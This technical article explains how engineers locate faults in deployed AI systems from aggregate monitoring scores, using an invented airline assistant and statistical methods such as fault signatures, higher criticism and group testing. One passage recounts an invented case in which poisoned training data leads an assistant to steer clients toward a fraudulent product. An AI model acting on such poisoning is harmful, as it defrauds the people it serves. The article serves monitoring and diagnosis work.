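# Localising problems in AI systems from aggregate monitoring signals

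## What monitors measure and what it means to locate a problem

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves while people use it. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer service collect many measurements and often condense them into a few figures, such as a complaint rate, a benchmark score or an average anomaly score. Each of these is an aggregate score, a single number that summarises many inputs, steps, internal values or components. A local monitor scores one input, step, internal state or component at a time. Aggregate scores take little work to produce and are easy to follow, but many different faults can cause the same rise in a score, and whoever repairs the system needs to know which part is at fault.

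Monitoring deployed AI systems is still a young practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system in operation as monitoring, whether continuous or occasional. They held three workshops in 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and found no trusted standards for methods or tools. Some workshop participants did not know what to measure, and one was unsure what the plan was after a monitor detects an anomaly.

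*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Customers complain about the system, so the cause of a complaint may lie entirely outside the model.

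### An example with four parts

An airline's customer-service assistant, invented here as an example, has four parts. A router classifies each message by type of request. A document search retrieves passages from the airline's policy pages. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, writes a reply from the message and the passages. The model can also call a tool that changes bookings and takes payments. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and for two months about 2.0% of them have ended in a complaint. On Tuesday the figure is 2.9%, or 90 more complaints than usual.

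The airline now has three questions to answer: whether something is wrong or has changed (detection), which input, step, internal state or component the problem is in (localisation), and what made that place go wrong (the cause). Suppose the rise is real, the problem is in the document search, and the cause is a new edition of the baggage policy, which someone uploaded on Monday in a format the search cannot index. An engineer could establish that the search is returning outdated passages without learning why. She could also end the complaints by restoring the files from before the upload, without knowing what was wrong with the new ones.

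Engineers who diagnose faults in machinery distinguish detecting a fault from localising it, which they call isolation. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) represents the state of a system as a list of numbers *f* = (*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ), one for each possible fault, where zero means that the fault is absent. Detection means deciding whether any of these numbers is nonzero, while isolation means deciding this separately for every *f*ⱼ. If each of the airline's four parts can be either healthy or faulty, detection chooses between two answers and isolation between sixteen. Naming the faulty modules also detects a fault, as *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) points out for the software that interprets sensor data, but a fault can be detected without naming any module. Usage varies beyond these two terms. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated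 Driving* (2023) adds a further task, identification, which determines the type, shape and size of a fault after isolation has found its location.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on 86 incident tasks in ordinary cloud services: 32 on detection, 28 on localisation, 13 on root cause and 13 on repair. Every combination of model and agent design did better at detection than at localisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 68.8% of the detection tasks and 53.6% of the localisation tasks. It found the root cause in only 2 of 13 cases but made a successful repair in 10 of 13. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the counts are small and the faults were not in AI systems, so the gap between the tasks is of more interest than the percentages. The tasks also do not become steadily harder from detection through to repair. GPT-4o-mini, in the agent design that the paper proposes,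 did slightly better on root causes (38.5%) than on localisation (32.1%). When Yang and colleagues trained one part of their system further, its detection rate on 22 new tasks rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, while localisation fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. That fall amounts to about one task, but localisation certainly did not improve as detection did.

One reason for the gap is that the symptoms people notice are often secondary effects of the fault, as *Finding faults* (2021) notes in a review of diagnosis for computer-controlled industrial equipment. In the airline's case, the search returns an old passage, the model then quotes the wrong baggage fee, the tool works correctly and charges that fee, and the customer complains about the charge.

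### The levels of monitoring

A monitor can take readings at any of several levels. The table lists them from coarsest to finest, with what the airline would record at each and what access it would need.

| Level | What the monitor records | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Complaints per day divided by conversations per day | User feedback and a count of conversations |
| Slice: traffic that shares a recorded attribute | The complaint rate among mobile-app users, or on one model version | The same, plus a label for the attribute on each conversation |
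| Single input | A score for one message and its reply, for example from a classifier that flags wrong answers | The text of messages and replies |
| Step in a run | The router's choice, the passages from the search, the full prompt, each tool call and its result | Logs of the deployed system |
| Token: a word or fragment of a word | The probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote | Token probabilities from whoever runs the model |
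| Activation | The numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input | A running copy of the model with recording switched on |
| Component | What changes when an engineer alters or replaces one part, such as the search or a single layer of the network | Control over that part; for a layer, the model's weights (its trained parameters) |

The bottom two rows are easy to confuse. An activation lasts only for one request, while a component remains across all requests. An unusual activation in layer 20 may therefore be caused by an unusual message rather than a fault in the layer.

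Which level of a system to monitor is a separate choice from which kind of monitor to use. Song and colleagues list inputs, outputs, internal states and chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) as things to watch, and filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors as ways of watching them. The hardware that runs the model can also fail. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, notes that fragmented memory on graphics processors can make a service drop occasional requests while still passing its standard health checks. In another example from the survey, a model may report low confidence in an answer either because the question is hard or because the hardware is short of memory. Telling these causes apart requires readings from both the model and the hardware for the same request, and Sisodia found no existing system that connects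 them.

Writers usually describe access to AI systems as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only, and white-box access includes the model's weights and activations. Definitions of grey-box access vary. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes limited access to internals such as activations and token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, with no view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, along with source code and training data, into a separate "outside-the-box" category. An investigator with "grey-box access" may therefore have activations or logs without having both, so it is safer to name the specific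 records available.

Access also depends on time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. New requests overwrite activations almost at once, and the full prompt usually vanishes with the request unless someone has logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they normally remain with the developer. An airline that rents its model from another company therefore cannot recover Tuesday's activations and never held the weights. Rerunning Tuesday's messages only partly helps, because the model may reply differently to the same prompt, the policy pages may have changed, and the provider may have updated the model without notice.

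### Baselines, thresholds and errors

Whether 2.9% is a high complaint rate depends on the baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which the airline compares a new reading. Here the baseline is two months of daily rates with a mean of 2.0%. Those rates scattered around the mean, and the standard deviation measures the scatter: it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.2 percentage points. The z-score expresses a new reading *x* as a distance from the baseline mean *μ* in units of the standard deviation *σ*:

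z = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* = (2.9 − 2.0) / 0.2 = 4.5

A threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. If the airline sets it at z = 3, any day above 2.6% triggers an alarm, and Tuesday was well above that. A high z-score means the day was unusual compared with the baseline, but it does not necessarily mean that anything broke, because readings also move with ordinary changes in use, such as a holiday rush.

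Three kinds of error can follow. Suppose the airline reviews 320 past days and finds that 20 of them had a real fault.

- The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free days on which the alarm went off. With 6 alarms on 300 such days, it is 2%.
- The missed-fault rate is the share of faulty days without an alarm. If the alarm stayed silent on 5 of the 20, it is 25%.
- False isolation is a correct alarm that someone blames on the wrong place. If engineers blamed the wrong part after 3 of the 15 correct alarms, they committed it in 20% of those cases.

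Six of the airline's 21 alarms, or 29%, were false even though the false-alarm rate was 2%, because fault-free days far outnumber faulty ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. No threshold can prevent false isolation, because a complaint rate of 2.9% does not indicate which part has failed.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a monitor without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases the monitor catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three bad conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad conversation scores higher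 in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC applies only to the level at which the monitor assigned its scores, so a monitor could rank whole conversations almost perfectly and still be useless for finding the faulty step within any of them.

### Several meanings of "where"

Suppose the airline finds that all the extra complaints come from passengers travelling with pets. It now knows which users the problem affects, but this finding is equally consistent with the router misfiling their requests, the search lacking the right page, the model misreading that page, or the tool charging the wrong fee. If the model is at fault, an engineer can then ask which layer of the network contains the error, or which training examples caused it. These are all questions about where the problem is, and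 answering one may leave the others open.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case of this kind, in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, who holds the training data, links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the model's later training. The firm, which has only its own logs and documents, can show that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. An outside regulator can demonstrate the pattern of harm but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. The case shows how people can reach different but compatible answers about one incident, though an invented case is not evidence of how often investigators would succeed.

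The fault may lie between parts, so a list of faults with one entry for each of the four parts would be incomplete. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes systems in which information disappears or goes to the wrong place between stages while every component reports success. At the airline, the search might find the right page, but the code that assembles the prompt might cut off the page's last paragraph.

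Even when a problem has been located accurately, that location may not be the best place to repair it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a fact and then restores internal states one by one to see which ones bring back the right answer. The results did not indicate which layer an engineer should edit to change the fact. The paper does not dismiss tracing for this reason, but suggests that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) studied how to make models forget specific information. The researchers could accurately identify a structure they had planted in a model, but this did not predict which intervention would work better.

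The inference also fails in the other direction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) presents a case in which edits at a chosen location changed a model's truthfulness, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there. But when the researchers compared the best possible edit at each location, randomly chosen locations did just as well. In the weakest sense of "located", a behaviour is located anywhere an edit changes it, which is close to a tautology. To be useful, a claim about location must specify its level, and the location must outperform a random alternative at that level.

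The airline's engineers first work out how far the complaint rate can help them locate a fault, which depends on whether different faults leave different patterns in the available scores (isolability). They also check that Tuesday's alarm reflects a fault. They then divide the rate into slices, look for the responsible input or step, and read the model's internal states if they have access to them. After that, they trace the fault to a component and test the claim by changing that component. They use what they learn to choose monitors for the next alarm.

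## When an overall score can show where a problem sits

A single overall score can show where a problem is only if just one part of the system can move that score. The airline's complaint rate cannot do this, because a fault in any of the four parts would raise it. Several overall scores together can locate a fault if each fault moves a different combination of them. Even then, combining many local readings into one score can dilute a fault's effect until it can no longer be detected, and some faults are strong enough to detect but too weak to locate.

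### Fault signatures

Control engineers, who build monitors for machines such as aircraft, keep a table of which faults affect which scores. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS)* (Varga, 2018) describes the usual setup. The monitor has access to the machine's commands and measured outputs, but not to the noise and outside disturbances, such as wind turbulence, that also affect those outputs. It uses the commands and outputs to compute residuals, which are signals that stay near zero while the machine behaves normally. It then compares each residual with a threshold to produce a list of zeros and ones.

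The table has one row for each residual and one column for each fault, with a 1 where the fault moves the residual and a 0 where it doesn't. Each column is its fault's signature. To locate a fault, an engineer looks for the column that matches the current list of zeros and ones.

Suppose the airline tracks two more scores alongside its complaint rate. One is the share of conversations in which the search returned outdated or irrelevant passages. The other is the share of bookings that staff had to restore because the assistant made a change nobody had requested. A router fault raises both, because a misfiled message sends the search to the wrong pages and causes the tool to perform the wrong kind of transaction.

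| Score | Router fault | Search fault | Model fault | Tool fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsuitable passages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restored bookings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the complaint rate alone, the table has one row and all four columns are identical, so Tuesday's rise fits every fault equally well. Adding the other two scores makes every column different. If complaints and unsuitable passages rise while restored bookings stay normal, the pattern is 1-1-0, which matches only a fault in the search.

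*m* yes/no scores can produce 2^*m* patterns. The pattern of all zeros means nothing is wrong, so at most 2^*m* − 1 single faults can have signatures of their own. One score can distinguish one fault from normal operation, two scores can distinguish three, and three scores seven. The airline therefore needs at least three scores for its four parts.

Two faults can have the same signature even when there are enough scores. For example, the code that assembles the prompt might cut off the last paragraph of a policy page. This would raise complaints without affecting the passages that the search returned or the bookings, so its signature is 1-0-0, the same as a fault in the model. Engineers who had left this code out of their table would blame the model, a false isolation.

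Two simultaneous faults can also produce the same signature as a single fault. If each score rises when at least one fault that affects it is present, a search fault (1-1-0) and a tool fault (1-0-1) together produce 1-1-1, which is the router's signature. A search fault and a model fault together produce 1-1-0, the same as a search fault alone, so the engineers would repair the search and overlook the model.

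The limit of 2^*m* − 1 applies only to yes/no scores. With at least two scores, the sizes of the changes provide more information. Suppose a search fault adds two points to the share of customers who write again the same day for every point it adds to the complaint rate, while a model fault adds only a third of a point. Both faults raise both scores, so their yes/no signatures are identical, but the ratio between the two rises distinguishes them however severe the fault is. A single score provides no such ratio, so a mild search fault and a severe tool fault could both produce the same complaint rate of 2.9%.

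### How many faults the scores can separate

Isolability compares two faults at a time. For several faults at once, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* uses a stricter property called κ-diagnosability. A set of tests is κ-diagnosable if an engineer can always correctly identify all the active faults from the results, provided that no more than κ are active. In other words, no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same results. The airline's three scores are 1-diagnosable, because all four single faults have different signatures, but they are not 2-diagnosable, because a search fault combined with a tool fault has the same signature as a router fault.

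The paper gives the example of a car that detects obstacles using a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A third module fuses the two sets of obstacles. One test compares the lidar's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the fused set. Suppose both tests fail. A camera fault would explain this, but so would faults in both the lidar and the fusion module. The paper counts a faulty module and its faulty output as two separate failures, so the camera explanation involves two failures and every other explanation involves at least four. The test results alone don't identify the faulty module, but an engineer who also knows that at most two failures are active can conclude that the camera is at fault.

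*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives a related example, adapted from research on multiprocessor computers. Five processors form a ring, and each one tests the next. Healthy processors give correct verdicts, while faulty ones may give any verdict. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports it, and the engineer can identify it from the full set of results. But if processors 1 and 2 are both faulty and each approves the next one, the results can be the same as when processor 1 alone is faulty and approves processor 2.

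For such a system to identify up to *t* faulty processors, it needs at least 2*t* + 1 processors, so that the healthy ones are always in the majority. At least *t* others must also test each processor, and the tests must meet a further condition on how they connect different groups. A ring of five has enough processors for *t* = 2, but only one neighbour tests each processor, so *t* can be at most 1. Adding processors to the ring would not raise this limit without adding tests between them.

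The reliability of the tests matters as much as their number. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* applies 18 tests to obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. How many failures the tests are guaranteed to identify depends on what engineers can assume about each test.

| Assumption about each test | Guaranteed number of failures |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | 5 |
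| It may also pass when everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| It may pass whatever is faulty, but never fails without a fault | 0 |

The middle assumption allows for parts that make the same mistake, such as two image classifiers trained on similar data. The last assumption is the easiest to satisfy in practice. A guarantee of zero means that any diagnosis could be wrong, not that all of them will be.

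In one simulated drive, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. At first the radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed, and the monitor attributed the fault to the camera 7.19 seconds before the collision. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. Because the camera and the lidar both missed it, their outputs agreed, and for a short time the monitor raised no alarm.

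The experiments also suggest that the best method for detection need not be the best for localisation. One simple rule treated everything that a failed test had checked as faulty. It decided correctly whether there was any fault in 89.1% of test samples. A probabilistic method that weighed all the results together was correct in 76.7%, because it sometimes explained a failed test as a false alarm. The probabilistic method was better at identifying individual failures, with 93.3% of its judgements correct against 84.9% for the simple rule. High accuracy is easier to reach on this task because most possible failures are absent at any given moment, and the probabilistic method still missed about a third of the failures that were present. All these results come from a simulator and only 165 test samples.

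### Locating a change as readings arrive

Signatures are less clear when scores fluctuate from day to day, because a single day's readings may fit several faults about equally well. The airline can wait for more readings, but it has to decide how long.

For two competing explanations, the standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. After each reading, the test updates the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of all the readings so far under one explanation, divided by their probability under the other. It stops when this number becomes large enough in either direction. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the theory. When the readings are independent and follow known distributions, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. For a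 small error rate *α*, the average number is approximately

ln(1/*α*) / *I*,

where *I* is the average amount that each reading adds to the logarithm in favour of the true explanation. If the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two explanations predict means that differ by *δ*, then *I* = *δ*²/2.

Suppose a search fault raises the complaint rate by 2 standard deviations and the unsuitable-passages score by 0.5, while a model fault raises the complaint rate by the same amount but leaves the passages score unchanged. Detecting the model fault with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about ln(1,000) / (2²/2), or 3.5 days. Distinguishing it from a search fault with an error rate of 1 in 100 takes about ln(100) / (0.5²/2), or 37 days. The complaint rate doesn't help distinguish them, because both faults raise it equally. If both faults also changed the passages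 score equally, *I*, the divisor in the second calculation, would be zero, and no amount of waiting would separate them.

Igor Nikiforov combined the two decisions into a single problem, known as change detection with isolation. The procedure has to raise an alarm and name the type of change at the same time. Its designer limits how often it may raise false alarms and how often it may name the wrong change, then looks for the procedure with the shortest worst-case delay within those limits. For small error rates, the shortest possible delay is roughly the time needed to distinguish the hardest fault from normal operation or the time needed to distinguish the two most similar faults, whichever is longer. In the airline's case, distinguishing the two faults takes about ten times longer. An airline that does not want to leave the problem unaddressed for 37 days would therefore raise the alarm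 first and name the fault later.

This theory requires a list of possible faults and a model of how each one affects the scores. It first applied to independent readings. The statistician T. L. Lai, whose work Tartakovsky and colleagues review, extended it to readings that depend on each other, as complaint rates on neighbouring days usually do.

### How pooling hides a local fault

The airline could also pool local scores, for example by taking the mean or maximum anomaly score across all the messages in a day. Whether a fault still shows in the pooled score depends on how many parts it affects, how strongly it affects them, and how many healthy parts are pooled with them.

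Suppose that each part's score is independent of the others and, for a healthy part, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The parts could be messages, steps or words. A fault adds *δ* to the scores of *k* parts out of *n*. This raises the mean by *kδ*/*n*. Since the mean of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, the rise in units of that standard deviation is

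*kδ* / √*n*.

When 20 of 200 parts are affected and *δ* = 4, the mean rises by 80/√200, or 5.7 of its standard deviations, which is easy to detect. When 20 of 10,000 parts are affected, it rises by 80/√10,000, or 0.8 standard deviations. The fault is equally severe, but 9,800 more healthy parts dilute its effect on the mean. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the mean would now reveal the fault about 6% of the time.

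If the overall score is instead the maximum of the part scores, keeping false alarms at 1% with 10,000 healthy parts requires a threshold of 4.75, which each healthy part exceeds with a probability of about one in a million. An affected part, whose score centres on 4, exceeds this threshold with a probability of 23%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.77²⁰, or about 99%. The part with the highest score is almost always an affected one, so the maximum also helps locate the fault. On average, though, only four or five of the 20 exceed the threshold, so the monitor detects the fault almost every time but identifies less than a quarter of the affected parts.

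The maximum is not always a better choice than the mean. The table compares the two, with each threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Affected parts | Added to each score | Rise in the mean, in its standard deviations | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 4 | 5.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 of 10,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 6% | 99% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.6% | 2% |

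The mean works best for faults that affect many parts slightly, and the maximum for faults that affect a few parts strongly. In the last row, the mean detects the fault almost every time, but neither score can locate it, because an affected part looks nearly the same as a healthy one.

With a fixed threshold, either score may flag conversations simply because they are long or short, since the number of parts varies with length. For 200 parts, a threshold of 3.89 gives the maximum a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the airline applied the same threshold to a conversation with 10,000 parts, there would be as many chances of a false alarm as in 50 of the shorter ones, and the rate would rise to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The mean has the opposite problem. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms for 200 parts gives about 23% for 20 parts and practically none for 10,000. Probes that pool scores from individual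 tokens are also affected by length.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the scores being independent. If every pair of scores had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the mean over 10,000 parts would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the rise in the last row would shrink from 5.0 standard deviations to 0.5. Changes in the mix of traffic can easily produce such correlations, because they move many scores together.

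### Faults that can be detected but not located

Statisticians have worked out how weak and rare a fault can be before no method can locate it. Much of this research comes from genetics, where a disease may slightly alter the activity of a few genes among thousands. In *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, Klaus and Strimmer (2011) make the same distinction between detection and localisation, which they call identification.

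The standard model again has *p* parts with normally distributed scores. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, describe the fault with two numbers. The first, *ϑ* (theta), lies between 0 and 1 and determines how rare the affected parts are: each part has a probability of *p*^(−*ϑ*) of being affected, so a larger *ϑ* means fewer affected parts. The second, *r*, determines how much the fault adds to each affected score, which is

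*τ* = √(2*r* ln *p*).

The scale √(2 ln *p*) is roughly the highest score to expect among *p* healthy parts, so at *r* = 1 a typical affected part scores about as high as the highest-scoring healthy one. As *p* grows, three boundaries separate what is possible from what is not.

**Detection** is possible if *r* is greater than *ρ**(*ϑ*), where

- *ρ**(*ϑ*) = 0 for *ϑ* ≤ 1/2,
- *ρ**(*ϑ*) = *ϑ* − 1/2 for 1/2 < *ϑ* ≤ 3/4,
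- *ρ**(*ϑ*) = (1 − √(1 − *ϑ*))² for 3/4 < *ϑ* < 1.

Above this boundary, some test has false-alarm and missed-fault rates that both approach zero. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. The zero in the first case means that fault strengths that grow more slowly than √(ln *p*) can be enough, not that every fault is detectable, however weak.

A method can find most of the affected parts if *r* > *ϑ*. Below this boundary, the best method makes about as many mistakes as declaring every part healthy.

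**Exact recovery**, which means naming every affected part and no healthy one, is possible if *r* > (1 + √(1 − *ϑ*))².

For *p* = 10,000 and *ϑ* = 0.6, about 40 parts are affected, and the boundaries fall at strengths of about 1.4, 3.3 and 7.0.

| Added to each affected score | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.4 | Neither detection nor localisation |
| 1.4 to 3.3 | Detection only |
| 3.3 to 7.0 | Naming most of the affected parts |
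| More than 7.0 | Naming all of them without error |

Between 1.4 and 3.3, a monitor could detect that something is wrong, but no analysis of the scores could find most of the affected parts. More computing power would not help, because the scores do not contain the information, so the engineers would have to collect different data.

The mean is the wrong score for this region. Whenever *ϑ* is greater than 1/2, the rise in the mean, measured in its own standard deviations, shrinks towards zero as *p* grows. The maximum uses only one part's score. Detection in this region requires the whole distribution of local scores.

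One method that uses the whole distribution is higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recount how the statistician John Tukey explained it. A young scientist performs 250 tests and is pleased to find 11 results that are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague then points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance. Tukey's idea was to test whether the number of significant results is itself unusually high:

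HC(*α*) = √*N* × (share of results significant at level *α* − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

For the young scientist this gives −0.43. Tukey suggested treating only values of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect. Donoho and Jin calculate HC(*α*) for every level *α* up to a chosen limit, often 1/2, and take the largest value. The method can therefore respond to a modest excess of fairly high scores even if no single score is remarkable.

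Suppose a fault adds 3 to the scores of 40 out of 10,000 parts. About 14.7 parts would then score above 3.5, compared with 2.3 without the fault, and higher criticism at this level would be about 8. In Donoho and Jin's simulations without any effect, a version of the method that ignores the very smallest probabilities exceeded about 4 in only 1% of cases. Higher criticism would detect this fault more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for the maximum and 13% for the mean. The simulated version's threshold for 1% false alarms was also nearly the same with 1,000 parts (3.95) as with 125,000 (3.99), so it largely avoids the problem with conversations of different lengths.

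Donoho and Jin also simulated a million scores in which about 1,000 were affected with a strength of 2. In 100 repetitions, the higher-criticism values with and without the effect were well separated. Naming the affected parts is another matter. Klaus and Strimmer give a formula for the score at which a part is equally likely to be affected or healthy:

*z* = *τ*/2 + (1/*τ*) ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*),

where *ε* is the share of affected parts. Here the result is 4.45. Only about 7 of the 1,000 affected parts would score higher than this, along with about 4 healthy ones. For the earlier example of 20 affected parts in 10,000 with a strength of 4, the cutoff is 3.55, and about 13 of the 20 would exceed it, along with 2 healthy parts. That fault lies above the boundary for recovering most affected parts.

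The level *α* at which HC is largest also provides a cutoff, but Klaus and Strimmer warn that naming every part beyond it encourages false positives. As the share of affected parts falls to zero, the sensible cutoff rises without limit, because no affected parts are left to find. But for a strength of 2, the HC cutoff stays at about 3.35, a score that about four of 10,000 healthy parts would exceed.

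All three boundaries are asymptotic. They describe what happens as *p* grows without limit, so they can be misleading for realistic numbers of parts. With 40 of 10,000 parts affected, a strength of 2 is above the detection boundary of 1.4. But the expected value of HC is less than 2 at every level, and the threshold is about 4, so the method would usually miss the fault. A wide range of faults lies between the region where detection is impossible and the region where it is reliable, and a monitor detects these faults only some of the time.

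Real scores may also violate the assumption that values are independent and normally distributed. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. Under the theoretical assumptions, the probability of such a high result by chance was about 0.00005. When they estimated it by shuffling the actual data, it was about 0.01, 200 times as high. The result was still significant, but a monitor that raised false alarms 200 times as often as its designers expected would be of little use.

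### Locating a fault by choosing the groups

So far, the groups behind each score have been fixed. If engineers can choose which parts go into each group, overall scores become an effective way to locate a fault. Robert Dorfman proposed this approach, called group testing, in 1943 to screen US army recruits for syphilis. He suggested testing mixed blood samples, so that a single negative result could clear a whole group.

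Suppose the airline uploaded new versions of 1,000 policy pages on Monday, and one of them makes the assistant quote the wrong baggage fee. The engineers install 500 of the new pages, keep the old versions of the other 500, and ask the assistant the same question. If it quotes the wrong fee, the faulty page is among the 500 new ones. If it answers correctly, the faulty page is in the other half. They then split the suspect half in the same way. Ten of these tests, each giving only a yes or no about a whole group, narrow the 1,000 pages to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

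The engineers could also plan all ten tests in advance. They number the pages from 1 to 1,000 and write each number as ten binary digits. The first test includes every page whose first digit is 1, the second every page whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each failed test as 1 and each passed test as 0 gives the faulty page's number in binary. The engineers have designed their own signature table, whose ten rows allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different signatures.

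Like any signature table, it can fail when there are two faults. If pages 5 (binary 101) and 6 (binary 110) are both faulty, the failed tests spell 111, which is page 7. Locating several faults requires more tests. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* faulty parts from *n*, and each possibility needs its own pattern of results. Since *m* tests can produce at most 2^*m* patterns, the number of tests must be at least

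log₂ C(*n*, *k*).

For two faulty pages in 1,000, this gives a minimum of 19 tests, and for 20 faulty parts in 10,000, it gives a minimum of 205. A practical method may need more. One simple method is to find a faulty part by repeated halving, remove it, test the remainder, and begin again. For 20 faults in 10,000 parts, this takes up to 300 tests, still far fewer than testing every part separately.

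Group testing has three requirements, the first of which is being able to choose what goes into each group. An airline that can replace its policy pages can test them this way, but it cannot rearrange the internal parts of a model it rents from another company. A complaint rate for the whole system is a group test in which the group always contains everything, so repeating it does not narrow the search.

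The fault must also be repeatable. If the assistant quotes the wrong fee in only one conversation out of 50, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the pages in that test are sound. The fault must also appear whenever the faulty page is present, whatever the other pages contain. If the error arises only when two new pages contradict each other, halving may separate them, and then neither half will reproduce the problem. One component can also hide a fault in another, for example if another page supplies the correct fee.

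Finally, the tests must be reliable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* includes a model of imperfect tests in which each healthy part adds a small chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 0.1% for each page, a test of 500 healthy pages gives a false alarm about 39% of the time. Under this model, the large groups that make the search efficient also make each test more likely to give a false alarm.

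Even the airline's noisy complaint rate could serve as the test. Suppose the faulty page accounts for the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.9%, and the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the engineers test each arrangement of pages for a day and set the threshold halfway, at 2.45%, each day's result has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten results are right is about 88%, or about 99% if they test each arrangement for two days. These tests would expose customers to the fault, so replaying a failed question offline is preferable wherever the fault is repeatable enough.

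## Checking whether an alarm reflects a fault or a change in the background

The airline's engineers need to know whether a fault caused Tuesday's extra complaints before they look for a broken part. The calculations in the previous section assumed that a healthy system's readings scatter at random around a fixed mean. With real users, the mean moves, because different kinds of request fail at different rates and the mix of requests changes with the day of the week, the season and the news. These changes can set off an alarm or cancel out the effect of a real fault.

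### Changes in the mix of traffic

A larger service makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a day, and a classifier flags those that contain a bad reply. It flags 1.0% of conversations about computer code and 0.4% of all others. On weekdays, coding makes up 40% of the traffic, so the overall rate is

0.4 × 1.0% + 0.6 × 0.4% = 0.64%.

At weekends coding falls to 20%, and the overall rate becomes

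0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.52%.

The number of flags drops from 640 to 520 a day, although the chatbot works as before. If every conversation independently had a 0.64% chance of a flag, the daily rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.0064 × 0.9936 / 100,000), or 0.025 percentage points. The weekend drop is nearly five times as large. A monitor with a threshold of three standard deviations in either direction would raise a false alarm almost every Saturday.

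Suppose an update on Friday night damages the coding replies and raises their flag rate to 1.6%. The overall weekend rate is then 0.2 × 1.6% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.64%, the same as on a normal weekday, so it does not reveal a fault that adds 120 flags a day. The fault is obvious within the coding group, where 20,000 conversations normally produce about 200 flags, with a standard deviation of 14, and now produce 320.

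A simple formula separates the two effects. Let *w*_g be group *g*'s share of the traffic and *r*_g its flag rate, and let a prime mark the new period. The change in the overall rate *R* is

*R*′ − *R* = Σ (*w*′_g − *w*_g) *r*_g + Σ *w*′_g (*r*′_g − *r*_g).

The first sum, the mix part, is how much the total would have changed if every group had kept its old rate. The second, the within-group part, is the amount due to changes in the rates.

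| Change from a weekday, in percentage points | Mix part | Within-group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy weekend | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Weekend with the coding fault | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0 |

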